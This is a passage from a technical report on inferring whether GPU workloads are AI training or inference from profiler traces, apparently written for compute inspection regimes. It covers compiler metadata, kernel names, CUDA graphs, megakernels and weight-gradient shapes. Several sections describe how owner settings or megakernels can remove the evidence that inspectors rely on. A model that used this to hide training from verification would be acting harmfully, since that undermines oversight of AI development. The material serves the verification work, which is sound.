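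| HLO instruction | Size of result | Name in the metadata | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| `dot.44` | 10,000 × 10 | `dense_1/MatMul` | Forward pass |
| `dot.132` | 784 × 10 | `gradient_tape/dense_1/MatMul/MatMul` | Backward pass |
| `subtract.162` | 784 × 10 | `adam/AssignSubVariableOp` | Optimizer step |

With the metadata, the phases are obvious. The instruction names alone only distinguish a `dot` from a `subtract`. Even the amount of arithmetic is no help with the two multiplications, since each needs

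2 × 10,000 × 784 × 10 = 156.8 million operations

Without the metadata, a reader could still identify the job from details in the rest of the HLO that don't appear in the kernel names. `dot.132` sums contributions from all 10,000 images, and its result has the shape of the weight matrix. The optimizer's instructions contain the constants 0.9, 0.999 and 10⁻⁷, which are Adam's β₁, β₂ and ε. The module also returns new values for the weights and allows them to overwrite the old ones.

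The metadata can also mislead. The module is called `a_inference_train_mnist_6559__`, but the word "inference" does not reliably indicate the type of job, as with the `0_inference` label on the compiled PyTorch optimizer. Nearly every instruction has a source file and line number, but they all point to line 1196 of a file inside TensorFlow, not to the user's program.

Fusion preserves some of the metadata. Kulshreshtha's post *Questions about XLA instruction metadata* (March 2022) includes part of the optimized HLO for a recommendation model. One fused computation still contained a name beginning `Adam/gradients_1/gradients/dlrm`, although several other instructions in it had lost their operation type. The computation takes two tensors of 65,536 by 512 and produces one tensor of the same size and one of 512 numbers. Judging only from the shapes, the smaller output is probably a gradient for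 512 biases, summed over the batch.

### The jvp and transpose labels

JAX similarly records each operation as a path through the program. Toulme's *From JAX to VLIW* gives a forward-pass example for Google's TPU chips in which a sum inside a normalization has the path `jit(mini_attention)/jit(main)/rms_norm/reduce_sum`. When JAX differentiates a function, it adds the labels `jvp` and `transpose` to the path.

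The labels follow from how JAX computes gradients. It first works out how a small change in a function's input changes its output, which is a Jacobian-vector product, or jvp. For a layer Y = XW and a small change Ẇ in the weights, the change in the output is

Ẏ = XẆ

This is linear in Ẇ, so it has a transpose, which maps a derivative with respect to the output back to one with respect to the weights:

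W̄ = XᵀG

When JAX differentiates a function, it puts `jvp(...)` in the paths of forward operations and `transpose(jvp(...))` in the paths of backward operations. The path of a weight gradient typically looks like `jit(train_step)/.../transpose(jvp(...))/dot_general`, where `dot_general` is JAX's name for matrix multiplication.

A `transpose(jvp(...))` label is therefore strong evidence of a backward pass. A bare `transpose` is not strong evidence because it may only swap the two dimensions of a matrix, as `while/body/transpose[permutation=(1, 0)]` does in a screenshot in NVIDIA's *Profiling JAX programs on GPU*. A `jvp` label without the outer `transpose` is weaker evidence than the full label, since some scientific programs use forward derivatives and never run a backward pass.

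Even `transpose(jvp(...))` doesn't prove that the program updated any weights. A chemistry model may predict a molecule's energy and then differentiate that energy with respect to the atoms' positions to get the forces, which is inference with a backward pass. A weight update is ordinary arithmetic outside the differentiated function, so it normally has neither the `jvp` nor the `transpose` label.

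The labels `remat` and `checkpoint` can also point to training. They mark parts of a model that the programmer told JAX to recompute during the backward pass. AMD's *Generate a JAX performance report* describes an option that searches a trace's metadata for such keywords. XLA can also recompute results automatically when memory runs short, so recomputation without these labels could occur in inference too.

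JAX doesn't keep the names of ordinary Python functions by default, but a programmer can add a name to the path with `named_scope`, and that name survives compilation. A custom tag is less useful for telling the forward pass from the backward pass. JAX's *Attaching XLA Metadata with set_xla_metadata* notes that a tag around a block of operations applies to both.

### Whether the metadata reaches the trace

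The GPU's record of a kernel includes the kernel's name but not the path. XLA sends the extra information through NVTX labels on the host, which the profiler Nsight Systems displays beside the kernels. According to NVIDIA, a reader can see the lines of Python each kernel came from and the HLO code, including the body of a fused computation. This information looks like part of the GPU's record in the display, but a recording without NVTX would not include it.

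XProf, Google's profile viewer, also combines several sources. A diagram in Google's slides for the 2026 MLSys conference shows the host supplying XLA metadata and its own traces. OpenXLA's *HLO Op Stats Tool* describes the resulting table, which lists each HLO operation, the JAX operation that produced it, the number of runs and the total time. An inspector with that table could look for `transpose(jvp(...))` directly.

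Some figures in these views are compiler predictions. OpenXLA's *Trace Viewer Tool* says that the operation counts and bytes shown for an operation come from XLA at compile time. They therefore can't serve as an independent check on what the chip did.

The labels may also be incomplete. JAX keeps ten levels of the Python call stack by default, so the relevant line can be missing in a program with many layers of wrappers. NVIDIA also reports missing detail when XLA replays its kernels as a CUDA graph, a recorded sequence that the host starts with a single call. NVIDIA's *nsys-jax wrapper for Nsight Systems* describes a tool that works around such gaps by saving XLA's metadata separately and packing it with the trace.

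### How TensorRT builds an engine

TensorRT starts from a finished network. A programmer usually exports a trained model to ONNX, an open file format for model graphs, and TensorRT's builder reads the file. The weights are normally constants, so the builder can do some of the arithmetic in advance. Batch normalization is a good example. In inference it computes

γ(y − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

where y is the output of the layer before it, μ and σ² are a stored mean and variance, and γ and β are learned. If the earlier layer computes y = wx + b, the builder can replace its weights with

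w′ = γw / √(σ² + ε)

b′ = γ(b − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

and remove the normalization altogether. The trace then has no kernel for it and no fused kernel that includes it. Ordinary training can't use this shortcut because μ and σ² aren't fixed.

TensorRT's builder deletes layers whose results are unused and fuses others. It times candidate kernels, called tactics, on the GPU and keeps the fastest for each remaining or fused layer. It then writes the chosen kernels, the weights and the execution plan to a file called an engine. By default, an engine works only with the GPU model and TensorRT version that produced it. Timings vary a little, so two builds of the same network can select different kernels unless the second reuses the saved timings of the first. An inspector who rebuilt an engine to check it would have to allow for such differences.

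### Layer names, kernel names and verbosity

TensorRT gives fused layers names that list their parts. A layer `ip1` followed by a ReLU called `relu1` becomes `ip1 + relu1`. Element-wise layers may be named `PWN(...)`, short for pointwise. TensorRT's internal graph compiler handles longer stretches of a network, which can appear as `{ForeignNode[...]}` with only the first and last layers in the brackets. In a transformer, one such name can cover a large part of the model.

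These layer names are on the host side, and the kernels have their own names. A convolution might run as a kernel whose name begins with `sm80_xmma_fprop_implicit_gemm`, where "sm80" is a chip generation, "fprop" means forward propagation, and "implicit_gemm" means the kernel treats the convolution as a matrix multiplication. The names of kernels from the internal compiler usually begin with `__myl`.

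In kernel names, "dgrad" stands for data gradient and labels a backward convolution, but it can also appear in inference. Image generators and segmentation models often enlarge an image with a transposed convolution, which is the same calculation as the data gradient of an ordinary convolution, so TensorRT may choose a "dgrad" kernel for a forward pass.

The owner sets the profiling verbosity when building the engine, and there are three levels:

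- **Layer names only**, the default, puts the layer names in the NVTX labels.
- **Detailed** also makes available the layers' settings, the shapes and formats of their tensors, and the tactics that the builder chose. TensorRT's engine inspector can print this information.
- **None** leaves out the layer information.

A running program can reduce the detail in the NVTX labels but can't raise it above the level in the engine. An inspector who receives an engine built with "none" therefore can't recover the layer names by changing a profiler setting. Building with "none" doesn't rename the GPU kernels, so a kernel name containing "fprop" would remain. TensorRT takes the default layer names from the exported file, so they are only as informative as that file.

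### Whether a TensorRT engine proves inference

TensorRT has no automatic differentiation and no optimizer. An engine's weights are normally constants, and changing them requires rebuilding the engine or calling a separate function. Other tools are far more convenient for training. If the owner isn't disguising the workload, a TensorRT engine in the trace is good evidence that the kernels it launched were doing inference.

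The argument rests on how people normally use TensorRT, because computing gradients requires no special arithmetic. TensorFlow's training step consists of matrix multiplications, additions, square roots, sums and similar operations that also occur in inference. References to gradients appear in the metadata names but not in the HLO operations themselves. Once a framework has worked out the derivatives, the result is an ordinary graph that another program can run without having to derive them itself.

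ONNX, the file format TensorRT usually reads, can hold a backward pass and an optimizer step. Microsoft's ONNX Runtime, like TensorRT, began as inference software, but its training tools can take a forward model in ONNX format, derive the gradients, and write a training graph and a separate optimizer graph as ONNX files. TensorRT wouldn't necessarily accept these files, since some of their operations are Microsoft's own.

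A list of "inference-only" software in an inspection agreement would need regular updates, because tools can change. In 2023, *Operator Fusion in XLA* listed TVM AutoScheduler, Ansor, Rammer and the TorchScript compiler as limited to inference. The TVM project, which AutoScheduler is part of, now includes a set of optimizers and a function that derives gradients.

A more common problem is that training jobs can include inference. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, another program scores them, and the training program adjusts the model's weights. NVIDIA's NeMo-Aligner toolkit for this kind of training can generate the answers faster by using TensorRT-LLM, a version of TensorRT for language models. An inspector who sampled only that stage would correctly identify the kernels as inference but wrongly conclude that the whole job was inference.

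A TensorRT engine therefore suggests that the kernels it launched were running inference, provided the owner is using it in the normal way. It is not evidence about other programs on the same GPUs or about what happens to the engine's output. The absence of TensorRT is even weaker evidence of training, because `torch.compile` and XLA both handle training and inference.

The table compares the three compilers. "Default trace" means one that includes the host side, with the usual settings.

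| | `torch.compile` | XLA | TensorRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unit compiled** | A captured stretch of Python, with separate forward and backward graphs | A jitted function, which can be a whole training step | A network graph, normally a forward pass |
| **Source of kernel names** | A category and a list of operators; library names for most large multiplications | The HLO instruction, usually its main operation; library names for library calls | The chosen tactic or the internal compiler |
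| **What a default trace shows** | Descriptive kernel names since PyTorch 2.6, and host events for compiled regions | Kernel names, module names and NVTX labels with HLO and source lines | Kernel names, and layer names in NVTX labels |
| **What the owner's settings can remove** | The operator list in GPU kernel names; tensor shapes, which are off by default | The NVTX labels, and with them the `jvp` and `transpose` paths | The layer names |

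## Hand-written kernels, megakernels and CUDA graphs

Graph compilers name kernels by rule, so a reader who knows the compiler and its version can usually decode the names. Hand-written kernels, which include most attention kernels and many of the kernels in language-model servers, follow no such rule. CUDA graphs and megakernels change how many entries a trace has. A CUDA graph lets the host start hundreds of kernels with one call, while a megakernel does the work of hundreds of kernels in one.

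### Where a hand-written name comes from

A hand-written kernel is a function, usually written in Triton or in CUDA C++, NVIDIA's extension of C++. The programmer names the function, the compiler stores that name in the GPU binary so that the host can find the function, and the profiler copies it into the trace. C++ compilers often add argument types and template settings to the name, which is why some PyTorch kernel names are so long. Neither the GPU nor the profiler checks the name against the instructions that the kernel runs.

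*Chronicals* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning language models, includes the source of a Triton kernel called `fused_adamw_kernel`. AdamW is a variant of Adam that also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The kernel takes the weights, the gradients and Adam's two running averages as inputs, so the name is accurate. For a model with 494 million parameters, it launches 482,422 blocks, each of which updates 1,024 weights. If the programmer had called the function `kernel_7`, the trace would contain the same launch and block count, but no mention of an optimizer.

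Many programmers choose helpful kernel names. FlashAttention, a widely used family of attention kernels, has separate functions for the forward and backward passes, with `flash_fwd` or `flash_bwd` in their names. They have to be separate because the derivative of attention is a different calculation from attention itself. If the name is accurate, a `flash_bwd` kernel is strong evidence of a backward pass. The names of NVIDIA's matrix multiplication kernels include tile sizes and number formats, but these don't distinguish a forward multiplication from a backward one.

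At the other extreme, the small framework tinygrad generates its own kernels and typically gives them names like `r_64_32_8`, where "r" stands for reduction and the numbers are the sizes of the kernel's loops. Matrix multiplications and sums are both reductions, so a reader can tell from the name roughly how much work the kernel did but not which operator it ran.

If a hand-written kernel has an unhelpful name, the compiler's intermediate graph may not help identify it either. In *Investigating toch custom ops using torch.compile*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, a developer tried to record the inputs of the Triton kernels in vLLM, an open-source engine for serving language models. Some of those kernels ran inside custom operators and were missing from both the TorchDynamo and AOTAutograd graphs. The developer expected them to appear in an Nsight Systems trace, which would show their names but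 not their inputs. A reader normally has to find the source code of such a kernel to learn what it computes.

### A loss kernel that computes gradients early

Someone reading a trace can assign a kernel to the wrong phase of training even when its name is accurate. One example is the cross-entropy loss, which measures how well a language model predicted the next token.

The model's last layer multiplies its hidden state by a matrix W to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. If zⱼ is the logit for token j and t is the correct token, the loss is

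L = log(Σⱼ e^zⱼ) − z_t

The backward pass starts with the derivative of this loss with respect to each logit. Writing pⱼ for the probability that the model gives token j, which is e^zⱼ divided by the same sum, the derivative is

∂L/∂zⱼ = pⱼ − 1 for the correct token, and pⱼ for every other token

Suppose there are only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, and the first is correct. The sum of the exponentials of the logits is 11.11, the loss is 0.41, and the derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits are −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09. A kernel that has calculated the sum for the loss can calculate the derivatives with very little extra work, before any other part of the backward pass runs.

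Memory gives programmers a reason to do both at once. *Chronicals* uses the example of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, trained on 8 sequences of 2,048 tokens at a time. The number of logits is

8 × 2,048 × 151,936 ≈ 2.49 billion

which takes about 10 GB at four bytes each. An ordinary training program may need a second tensor of the same size for the derivatives. *Liger Kernel* (2024), which describes a collection of Triton kernels for training language models, avoids this by computing the derivatives in the forward function and writing them over the logits.

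A second version never stores all the logits. It splits the hidden states into chunks and computes the logits, loss and derivatives for each chunk before starting on the next. If H is a chunk of hidden states and G the derivatives of its logits, Liger's forward function also immediately computes GWᵀ and adds HᵀG to the gradient for W. The last layer's backward pass is therefore essentially finished when the forward function returns, and the backward function only has to scale the stored results if necessary and return them.

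The loss kernel appears on the GPU as `liger_cross_entropy_kernel`, with neither "forward" nor "backward" in the name. The host launches the whole calculation during the forward pass, before PyTorch's separate backward thread starts, so an inspector who divided the trace at that point would count a weight-gradient multiplication as forward work. This wouldn't conceal a full training run, because the backward passes of all the other layers would still follow. It would matter more in a run that updated only the last layer.

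The loss kernel alone also doesn't prove training. Developers compute the same loss when they test a finished model on new text.

Two runs of the same training script could produce different kernel names for the same mathematics. The current *Liger Kernel* package also implements several operations, including the fused loss, in NVIDIA's CuTe DSL, another Python-based kernel language. The user selects these versions with an environment variable, and operations without a CuTe version fall back to Triton.

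### Helion and kernels written by AI

Triton and CuTe DSL are part of a move towards writing kernels in Python. Helion is a newer language of this kind. Programmers use ordinary PyTorch syntax on tiles of a tensor, and the compiler chooses the low-level details. PyTorch's *Portable vLLM Model Inference Kernels in Helion* uses it to replace nearly all the forward-pass kernels that vLLM needs to run the Qwen3 language models in 8-bit precision.

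Without fusion, vLLM runs 16 kernels in sequence for each layer. `torch.compile` reduces this to 11, and the Helion version has 10. The compiler can't fuse across attention or the matrix multiplications because vLLM registers them as custom operators.

One of the new kernels, `silu_and_mul_dynamic_per_token_quant`, computes SwiGLU, then converts the result to 8-bit numbers with a separate scale for each token. Another kernel's name begins with `rms_norm`, whereas TorchInductor named AMD's RMSNorm kernel with a list of elementary operators such as `mean`, `pow` and `rsqrt`. Helion builds the GPU function's name from the name the programmer chose, so in this case the hand-written kernels are easier to identify than the generated ones.

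Engineers use Helion kernels because they can make a server faster. On NVIDIA's H100 and newer B200 GPUs, the Helion kernels other than matrix multiplication ran 1.13 to 1.73 times as fast as `torch.compile`'s. The matrix multiplications did less well. The standard version was 8% faster than NVIDIA's CUTLASS library on the H100 but ran at only 74% of the library's speed on the B200. The gain for the whole server was about 5%, or up to 9% when a smaller model proposed tokens for the main model to check. An owner who wants the fastest server may use Helion's multiplication on the H100 and a library kernel on the B200, so the same step would have a different name on each GPU.

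Helion also tunes its kernels automatically, generating and timing thousands of candidates for each tensor shape. A full search over 168 shapes can take a day. The candidates all come from one source function, so one kernel name can refer to many binaries with different tile and grid sizes. According to PyTorch, the Helion team is exploring ways to guide the search with a language model.

Language models can also write whole kernels. Like hand-written kernels, these get their names from functions in the source code, so a name is only as reliable as the generated code and any human review of it. Automated writing could make lists of known kernel names less useful to inspectors, because an owner could easily produce new kernels for every model and chip. Inspectors couldn't look up the new names, even if they were descriptive.

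### How a CUDA graph records and replays work

Helion takes tens of microseconds on the host to launch each kernel, which can be longer than a small kernel takes to run. PyTorch's engineers therefore consider CUDA graphs essential for good performance with Helion.

To create a CUDA graph, a program puts a stream into capture mode and runs the model's code once. CUDA records each kernel, its arguments and the kernels it depends on, but doesn't run the kernels. The program then turns the recording into an executable graph and replays it with one launch call whenever it has to run the same sequence again.

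*Look Ma, No Bubbles!* (Spector, Juravsky and colleagues, 2025) measured the saving with a dummy kernel on an H100. An ordinary launch took about 2.1 microseconds, and a launch within a CUDA graph took about 1.3. *MPK* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger saving on a B200 for Qwen3-8B, which needs 293 kernel launches per token. In eager mode the launches take 3.8 microseconds each, or 1.1 milliseconds per token. With a CUDA graph they take 0.8 microseconds each, or 0.2 milliseconds per token.

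CUDA graphs make a program less flexible, because it has to modify the graph or use another one if a tensor's shape or the control flow changes. Serving engines usually capture separate graphs for different batch sizes and choose between them as requests arrive.

Replay removes most of the host side of a trace. PyTorch's operators run on the host during capture but not during replay, so a recording that starts after capture has no `aten::mm` events, no tensor shapes, and none of the host-side events in which TorchInductor records its descriptive names. To get this information, an inspector would need the profiler running when the server starts and captures its graphs.

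The kernels themselves still run separately on the GPU, in the same way as before. Whether they appear in the trace depends on a profiler setting. NVIDIA's *User Guide* for its profiler Nsight Systems lists two modes:

- **Graph**, the default where the driver supports it, records each replay as one item. NVIDIA's *CUpti_ActivityGraphTrace2* documents the underlying record, which has a start time and a correlation ID for the launch but gives no view of the kernels inside.
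- **Node** records the individual kernels and other operations in the graph.

A default trace of a well-optimized server may therefore show one long item per token and no kernel names for most of the work, even though the owner has hidden nothing. An inspection agreement would have to specify node mode.

NVIDIA warns that node mode may slow the program significantly. A user in *[Callback API] Cuda graph profiling questions*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, ran into this overhead. According to the reply, NVIDIA's usual method patches software to trace each node, and a hardware-based method on Blackwell GPUs, such as the B200, can reduce the overhead considerably. NVIDIA has also removed a source of delay on the host when many GPUs run graphs at once. Even on older chips, an inspector could limit the slowdown by using node mode only for short samples.

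### How a megakernel runs a whole forward pass

A CUDA graph makes launches cheaper, but normally each kernel in it still has to finish before the next one can start. Spector, Juravsky and colleagues estimated what these boundaries cost for Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with 1.24 billion parameters. To produce one token for one user, the GPU has to read all 2.48 GB of the model's weights. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second, so this takes at least

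2.48 GB ÷ 3.35 TB/s ≈ 0.74 milliseconds

A conventional program launches seven kernels in each of the model's 16 layers. If the GPU loses 5 microseconds at each kernel while it launches, waits for the last blocks of the previous kernel and fetches its first data, the loss per token is

7 × 16 × 5 microseconds = 0.56 milliseconds

The maximum speed falls from about 1,350 tokens per second to 770. The solution was to replace the usual hundred or so kernels with one megakernel that runs the entire forward pass.

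A megakernel has to do scheduling work that the GPU normally does. An H100 has 132 processors that can run different blocks of a kernel at the same time. In the Llama megakernel, the host prepares a list of instructions for each processor before the launch. Each instruction is one of seven types, such as "attention" or "normalize, then multiply by the query, key and value weights". A small interpreter inside the kernel reads the next instruction and runs the matching code.

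The processors coordinate through counters in GPU memory. The counters start at zero, and each instruction adds one to a counter when it finishes. An instruction that needs the result waits until that counter reaches a set value. Meanwhile, the processor can start loading the weights for its next instruction, because weights don't depend on earlier results. This early loading usually isn't possible at an ordinary kernel boundary.

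On the H100, the megakernel produced a token in under a millisecond and used 78% of the available memory bandwidth. Spector and colleagues found it almost 2.5 times as fast as vLLM and over 1.5 times as fast as SGLang, another serving engine, even though both used CUDA graphs and `torch.compile`. On the B200, it was over 3.5 times as fast as vLLM. These figures are for one user and a very small model, where the gaps between kernels matter most.

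### Megakernels from a compiler and in a server

Spector and colleagues wrote their megakernel by hand for one model. Cheng and colleagues automated the process with Mirage Persistent Kernel (MPK), a compiler that programmers can select as a `torch.compile` backend. MPK splits each operator into tasks small enough for one processor, turning Qwen3-8B's 293 operators into 13,867 tasks.

MPK then works out which tasks need results from others. On an H100, 128 processors carry out tasks and the other four run schedulers, which hand out each task once its inputs are ready. For operators with predictable running times, MPK assigns tasks in advance to reduce communication. Attention takes longer for some requests than others, so MPK assigns attention tasks at run time.

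With one request at a time, MPK was 1.0 to 1.7 times as fast as the better of vLLM and SGLang, depending on the model and GPU. For Qwen3-8B on an A100, an older chip, MPK cut the time per token from 14.5 to 12.5 milliseconds, where the theoretical minimum is about 10. MPK also matters to inspectors because a programmer who has never written a kernel can now get a one-kernel trace by changing a few lines of a PyTorch program.

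Cohere's *Inside the megakernel serving engine for North Mini Code* (2026) describes a working server built around a megakernel. North Mini Code has 30 billion parameters, of which it uses 3.3 billion for each token. On one H100, the megakernel produced 292 tokens per second for a single request, 1.58 times vLLM's 185. In tests of the complete server with up to eight requests at once, token generation was 1.25 to 1.41 times as fast.

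Cohere's server handles prefill, the processing of each new prompt, with ordinary PyTorch kernels, then launches the megakernel once for each step of token generation. In the trace, an inspector would still see bursts of familiar kernels followed by a long, regular series of identical ones, which looks like a language model answering requests. MPK leaves less of this pattern because its megakernel also admits new requests and removes finished ones, so a single launch can continue through many tokens.

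### What a trace records about a megakernel

A profiler records a megakernel like any other kernel. The trace gives its name, start and end times, grid, and register and memory use, but several of these fields are less informative than usual. Cohere launches exactly one block per processor, so the grid size equals the number of processors on the chip and does not depend on the size of any tensor. MPK fixes the number of registers per thread for the whole kernel at what its most demanding type of task requires.

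Communication between GPUs can also disappear from the list of kernels. A megakernel doesn't return control to the host until it finishes, so the host can't call the usual communication libraries while it runs. The megakernel's own threads send the data instead. *Eliminating Hidden Serialization in Multi-Node Megakernel Communication* (2026) cites a system that replaces the 260 to 550 kernels of one mixture-of-experts layer with a single kernel. Such a layer sends each token to only a few of its many sub-networks, which are often on different GPUs. Hazy Research's *We Bought the Whole GPU, So We're Damn Well Going to Use the Whole GPU* (2025), the group's sequel to its Llama megakernel, describes a kernel that also hides communication in special threads. Anyone looking for communication kernels to analyze, as in the study of synchronization costs described earlier, would find none.

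The table compares what a trace contains for Qwen3-8B, using the 293 launches that Cheng and colleagues counted.

| How the model runs | Launch calls per token | What the trace lists per token |
|---|---|---|
| Separate launches | 293 | 293 kernels |
| CUDA graph, graph mode | 1 | One graph |
| CUDA graph, node mode | 1 | 293 kernels |
| Megakernel | At most 1 | At most one kernel |

A megakernel and a CUDA graph can look similar in a default trace, where each appears as a single entry, but only the CUDA graph contains separate kernels that the profiler can list when switched to node mode. A program can also replay a megakernel from a CUDA graph, in which case node mode would show the megakernel but not the operations inside it.

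The operators inside a megakernel are still identified, but in GPU memory rather than in the trace. In Cohere's design, each task has a descriptor of 32 integers. The first is a code for one of 16 operations, and others specify the layer and the part of the result to compute. A standard trace doesn't copy these descriptors, and anyone who obtained them would also need the source code to know which operation each code stands for.

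Engineers can build a more detailed record into the kernel itself. In *Understanding GPU Megakernels*, Qiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) added timestamps showing when each processor started and finished its tasks. They used separate runs for this because the extra instructions could affect the speed. An inspector could ask an owner for a kernel with similar timestamps, but would be relying on the owner's code for both the work and its record.

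### Splitting a megakernel back into kernels

An inspector could also ask the owner not to use a megakernel. The speed-ups over vLLM suggest that this would slow the workload considerably, but the systems compared differ in both their code for individual operators and how they launch them. Qiang, Xu and colleagues separated the two effects by splitting each layer of the Llama megakernel into five ordinary kernels. They kept the code for each operator and ran the kernels from a CUDA graph on an H100.

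The researchers first had to correct the megakernel. Its processors used counters to check whether others had finished, but the counters didn't guarantee that the new data was visible yet. When they reproduced this signalling in a separate test, processors sometimes read old data. The correction makes the megakernel slower because each processor has to wait for its results to become visible before it updates a counter.

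With ordinary CUDA graph replay, the separate kernels took 98.1 microseconds longer per token than the corrected megakernel. The researchers then turned on programmatic dependent launch, an NVIDIA feature that lets a kernel start and load its weights before the previous kernel has finished. With it, the separate kernels took 60.9 microseconds (5.7%) less per token than the corrected megakernel, but were still 3.4% slower than the original, uncorrected one.

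So for this model, the owner could provide a trace with a separate entry for every operation or small group of operations and lose little or no speed. Qiang and colleagues got a similar result with a second megakernel, where the two versions were within 0.1% of each other in speed. Both tests used the same small model on one GPU, so the slowdown could be larger for a system like Cohere's, whose megakernel fills idle processors with work from other parts of the layer. Cohere's code already includes the memory ordering that the Llama megakernel lacked.

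The faster separate kernels make the trace harder to interpret. A kernel that starts early spends part of its time waiting for the previous one, so its recorded duration can be longer than its actual work, and neighbouring kernels can overlap even within one stream.

### Whether a megakernel can train a model

None of these megakernels trains a model. The Llama and Cohere kernels only generate tokens, and Cheng and colleagues tested MPK only on serving. Training has less to gain from megakernels because its kernels are usually much larger. Cohere notes that one kernel per operation works well for training and prefill, where large matrix multiplications keep the whole GPU busy. AMD's SwiGLU kernel, which processed 32,768 tokens at once, ran for 505 microseconds, so a launch overhead of 2 microseconds would add only 0.4%.

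A single kernel can cover much of a training step for a small network. *Fully-fused Multi-Layer Perceptrons on Intel Data Center GPUs* (2024) puts the forward pass, the loss and most of the backward pass in one kernel for simple networks with layers up to 128 numbers wide. Because the layers are narrow, the kernel can keep intermediate results in the chip's fastest memory. The multiplication that produces the weight gradients runs outside the kernel, so it would have its own entry in a trace.

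For larger models, a mixture of megakernels and conventional kernels may be more practical than one kernel for everything. All operators in a megakernel have to share the same launch settings, which can leave some of them with too few registers. *One Megakernel is Not Enough* (2026) therefore proposes a planner that divides an inference program into regions and chooses a megakernel or conventional kernels for each. The same approach could in principle apply to training, since training needs no special arithmetic. Cheng and colleagues describe MPK's compiler as suitable for neural networks in general.

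For now, a megakernel in a trace is reasonable evidence of low-latency inference because people build megakernels for that purpose, as they do TensorRT engines. This evidence would weaken if training megakernels became common, because their trace entries would have the same fields as those of inference megakernels.

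## Evidence of training that survives without kernel names

Even if the kernels in a trace have numbers instead of names, an inspector can still use the times, the grid sizes and any recorded shapes to look for work that training needs and inference normally doesn't. The most distinctive example is the weight gradient, a matrix multiplication with unusual proportions.

### One layer, three multiplications

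AMD's transformer block, the source of the SwiGLU kernel discussed earlier, has a layer that expands each token from 2,048 numbers to 8,192. It processes 32,768 tokens at once. Let X be the layer's input, W its weights and G the derivative of the loss with respect to its output. A training step multiplies three pairs of matrices:

| | Calculation | Sizes multiplied | Size of result | Each entry sums over |
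|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Forward** | XW | (32,768 × 2,048) by (2,048 × 8,192) | 32,768 × 8,192 | 2,048 inputs |
| **Input gradient** | GWᵀ | (32,768 × 8,192) by (8,192 × 2,048) | 32,768 × 2,048 | 8,192 outputs |
| **Weight gradient** | XᵀG | (2,048 × 32,768) by (32,768 × 8,192) | 2,048 × 8,192 | 32,768 tokens |

Every entry takes one multiplication and one addition for each term in its sum, so all three calculations need the same amount of arithmetic:

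2 × 32,768 × 2,048 × 8,192 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹² operations

A GPU that sustains 500 trillion operations per second would need about 2.2 milliseconds for each. Duration alone therefore won't tell them apart.

In the forward multiplication, each row of the result depends on a single token, so a server can batch requests from different users without mixing them up. The weight gradient sums contributions from all 32,768 tokens, and its result has the shape of the weights, with no row for any particular token. Training has to sum over tokens because it turns many examples into one change to the model, while an ordinary forward pass through the layer never does.

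The input gradient in the table is much weaker evidence of training, because inference includes a multiplication with exactly the same shape. It occurs in the forward pass later in the same block, where another layer shrinks each token from 8,192 numbers back to 2,048.

Even the weight gradient's shape could in principle belong to a forward pass, with 2,048 tokens going through a layer with 32,768 inputs and 8,192 outputs. A single kernel of this shape is therefore weak evidence of training. The evidence is stronger if the same three numbers appear in all three arrangements, layer after layer.

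### Finding the weight gradient from grid sizes

If the host side is missing, the inspector has to work from grid sizes. With tiles of 128 by 128, the forward multiplication launches 16,384 blocks, the input gradient 4,096 and the weight gradient 1,024. Three kernels that take about the same time but have grids in the ratio 16:4:1 would fit this layer well.

A change in the number of tokens provides another test. NVIDIA's *Linear/Fully-Connected Layers User's Guide* explains that a larger batch produces more tiles in the forward pass and the input gradient, but not in the weight gradient. If the batch doubles to 65,536 tokens, the forward grid grows to 32,768 blocks and the input gradient's grid to 8,192. The weight gradient's grid stays at 1,024 blocks, but each block takes about twice as long.

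Neither test always works, because libraries sometimes split a long sum among extra blocks, and some newer kernels launch roughly one block per processor regardless of matrix size.

Some inference calculations also sum over tokens. The formulas in *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, show that attention adds up information from other tokens. But attention stays within one sequence, which is 4,096 tokens long in AMD's example, and its result still has a row for every token. Some methods for compressing a finished model compute XᵀX, which sums over the whole batch. For this layer, the result would be 2,048 by 2,048 instead of the shape of the weights.

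### Twice as much work backward as forward

For N tokens and a layer with P inputs and M outputs, the forward pass takes 2NPM operations and the backward pass takes 4NPM. PM is the number of weights, so training takes about six operations per weight per token and inference about two. How To Scale Your Model derives the same ratio of training to inference for the multiplications inside attention. These multiplications add about a quarter to the total for a model with the proportions of AMD's block.

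In practice, the ratio ranges from 1:1 to 3:1 depending on layer type, batch size and network depth, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. The first layer has a ratio of 1:1 because no earlier layer needs its input gradient.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, treat the extra computation as a physical constraint. The backward pass has to switch more transistors and use more energy than the forward pass, whatever the kernels are named.

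An inspector can see the ratio in a trace, though, only by knowing where the forward pass ends. If the layer above performs a total of 3.3 trillion operations, it could be training on 32,768 tokens or running inference on 98,304. With a reliable count of the tokens processed, the inspector could tell which. A model with 8 billion parameters that processes a billion tokens should perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations in inference and about 4.8 × 10¹⁹ in training.

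### Activations waiting for the backward pass

The weight gradient XᵀG needs the input X, which the forward pass used earlier, so the program must either keep X in memory, where it takes up 134 MB in 16-bit format, or recompute it. Other operators in the block also need their inputs or outputs again. These stored intermediate results are called activations.

How To Scale Your Model estimates that a transformer block has about 20 such tensors, each with one row per token and about as many columns as the model is wide. At two bytes per number, AMD's block would need

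2 × 20 × 32,768 × 2,048 ≈ 2.7 GB

A model with 32 of these blocks would hold about 86 GB. The textbook's example, with 4 million tokens, 64 blocks and a width of 8,192, comes to 84 TB across the cluster.

Inference can discard most activations as soon as the next operator has used them, but a language-model server keeps the keys and values that attention will need for later tokens (the KV cache). For 32,768 tokens in AMD's block, the cache would take up to 0.27 GB in 16-bit format, a tenth of the memory that training uses to store activations.

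The timing of memory use also differs between training and serving. During a training step, memory use rises through the forward pass and falls through the backward pass. A server's cache grows as its answers get longer and shrinks when requests finish, so its size depends on user requests instead of a fixed cycle.

A list of kernels doesn't record any of this, and PyTorch's memory log is off by default. Total GPU memory use measured from outside the program may stay flat, because PyTorch keeps freed memory for reuse and JAX normally reserves most of the GPU's memory when it starts.

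### The optimizer's pass over the weights

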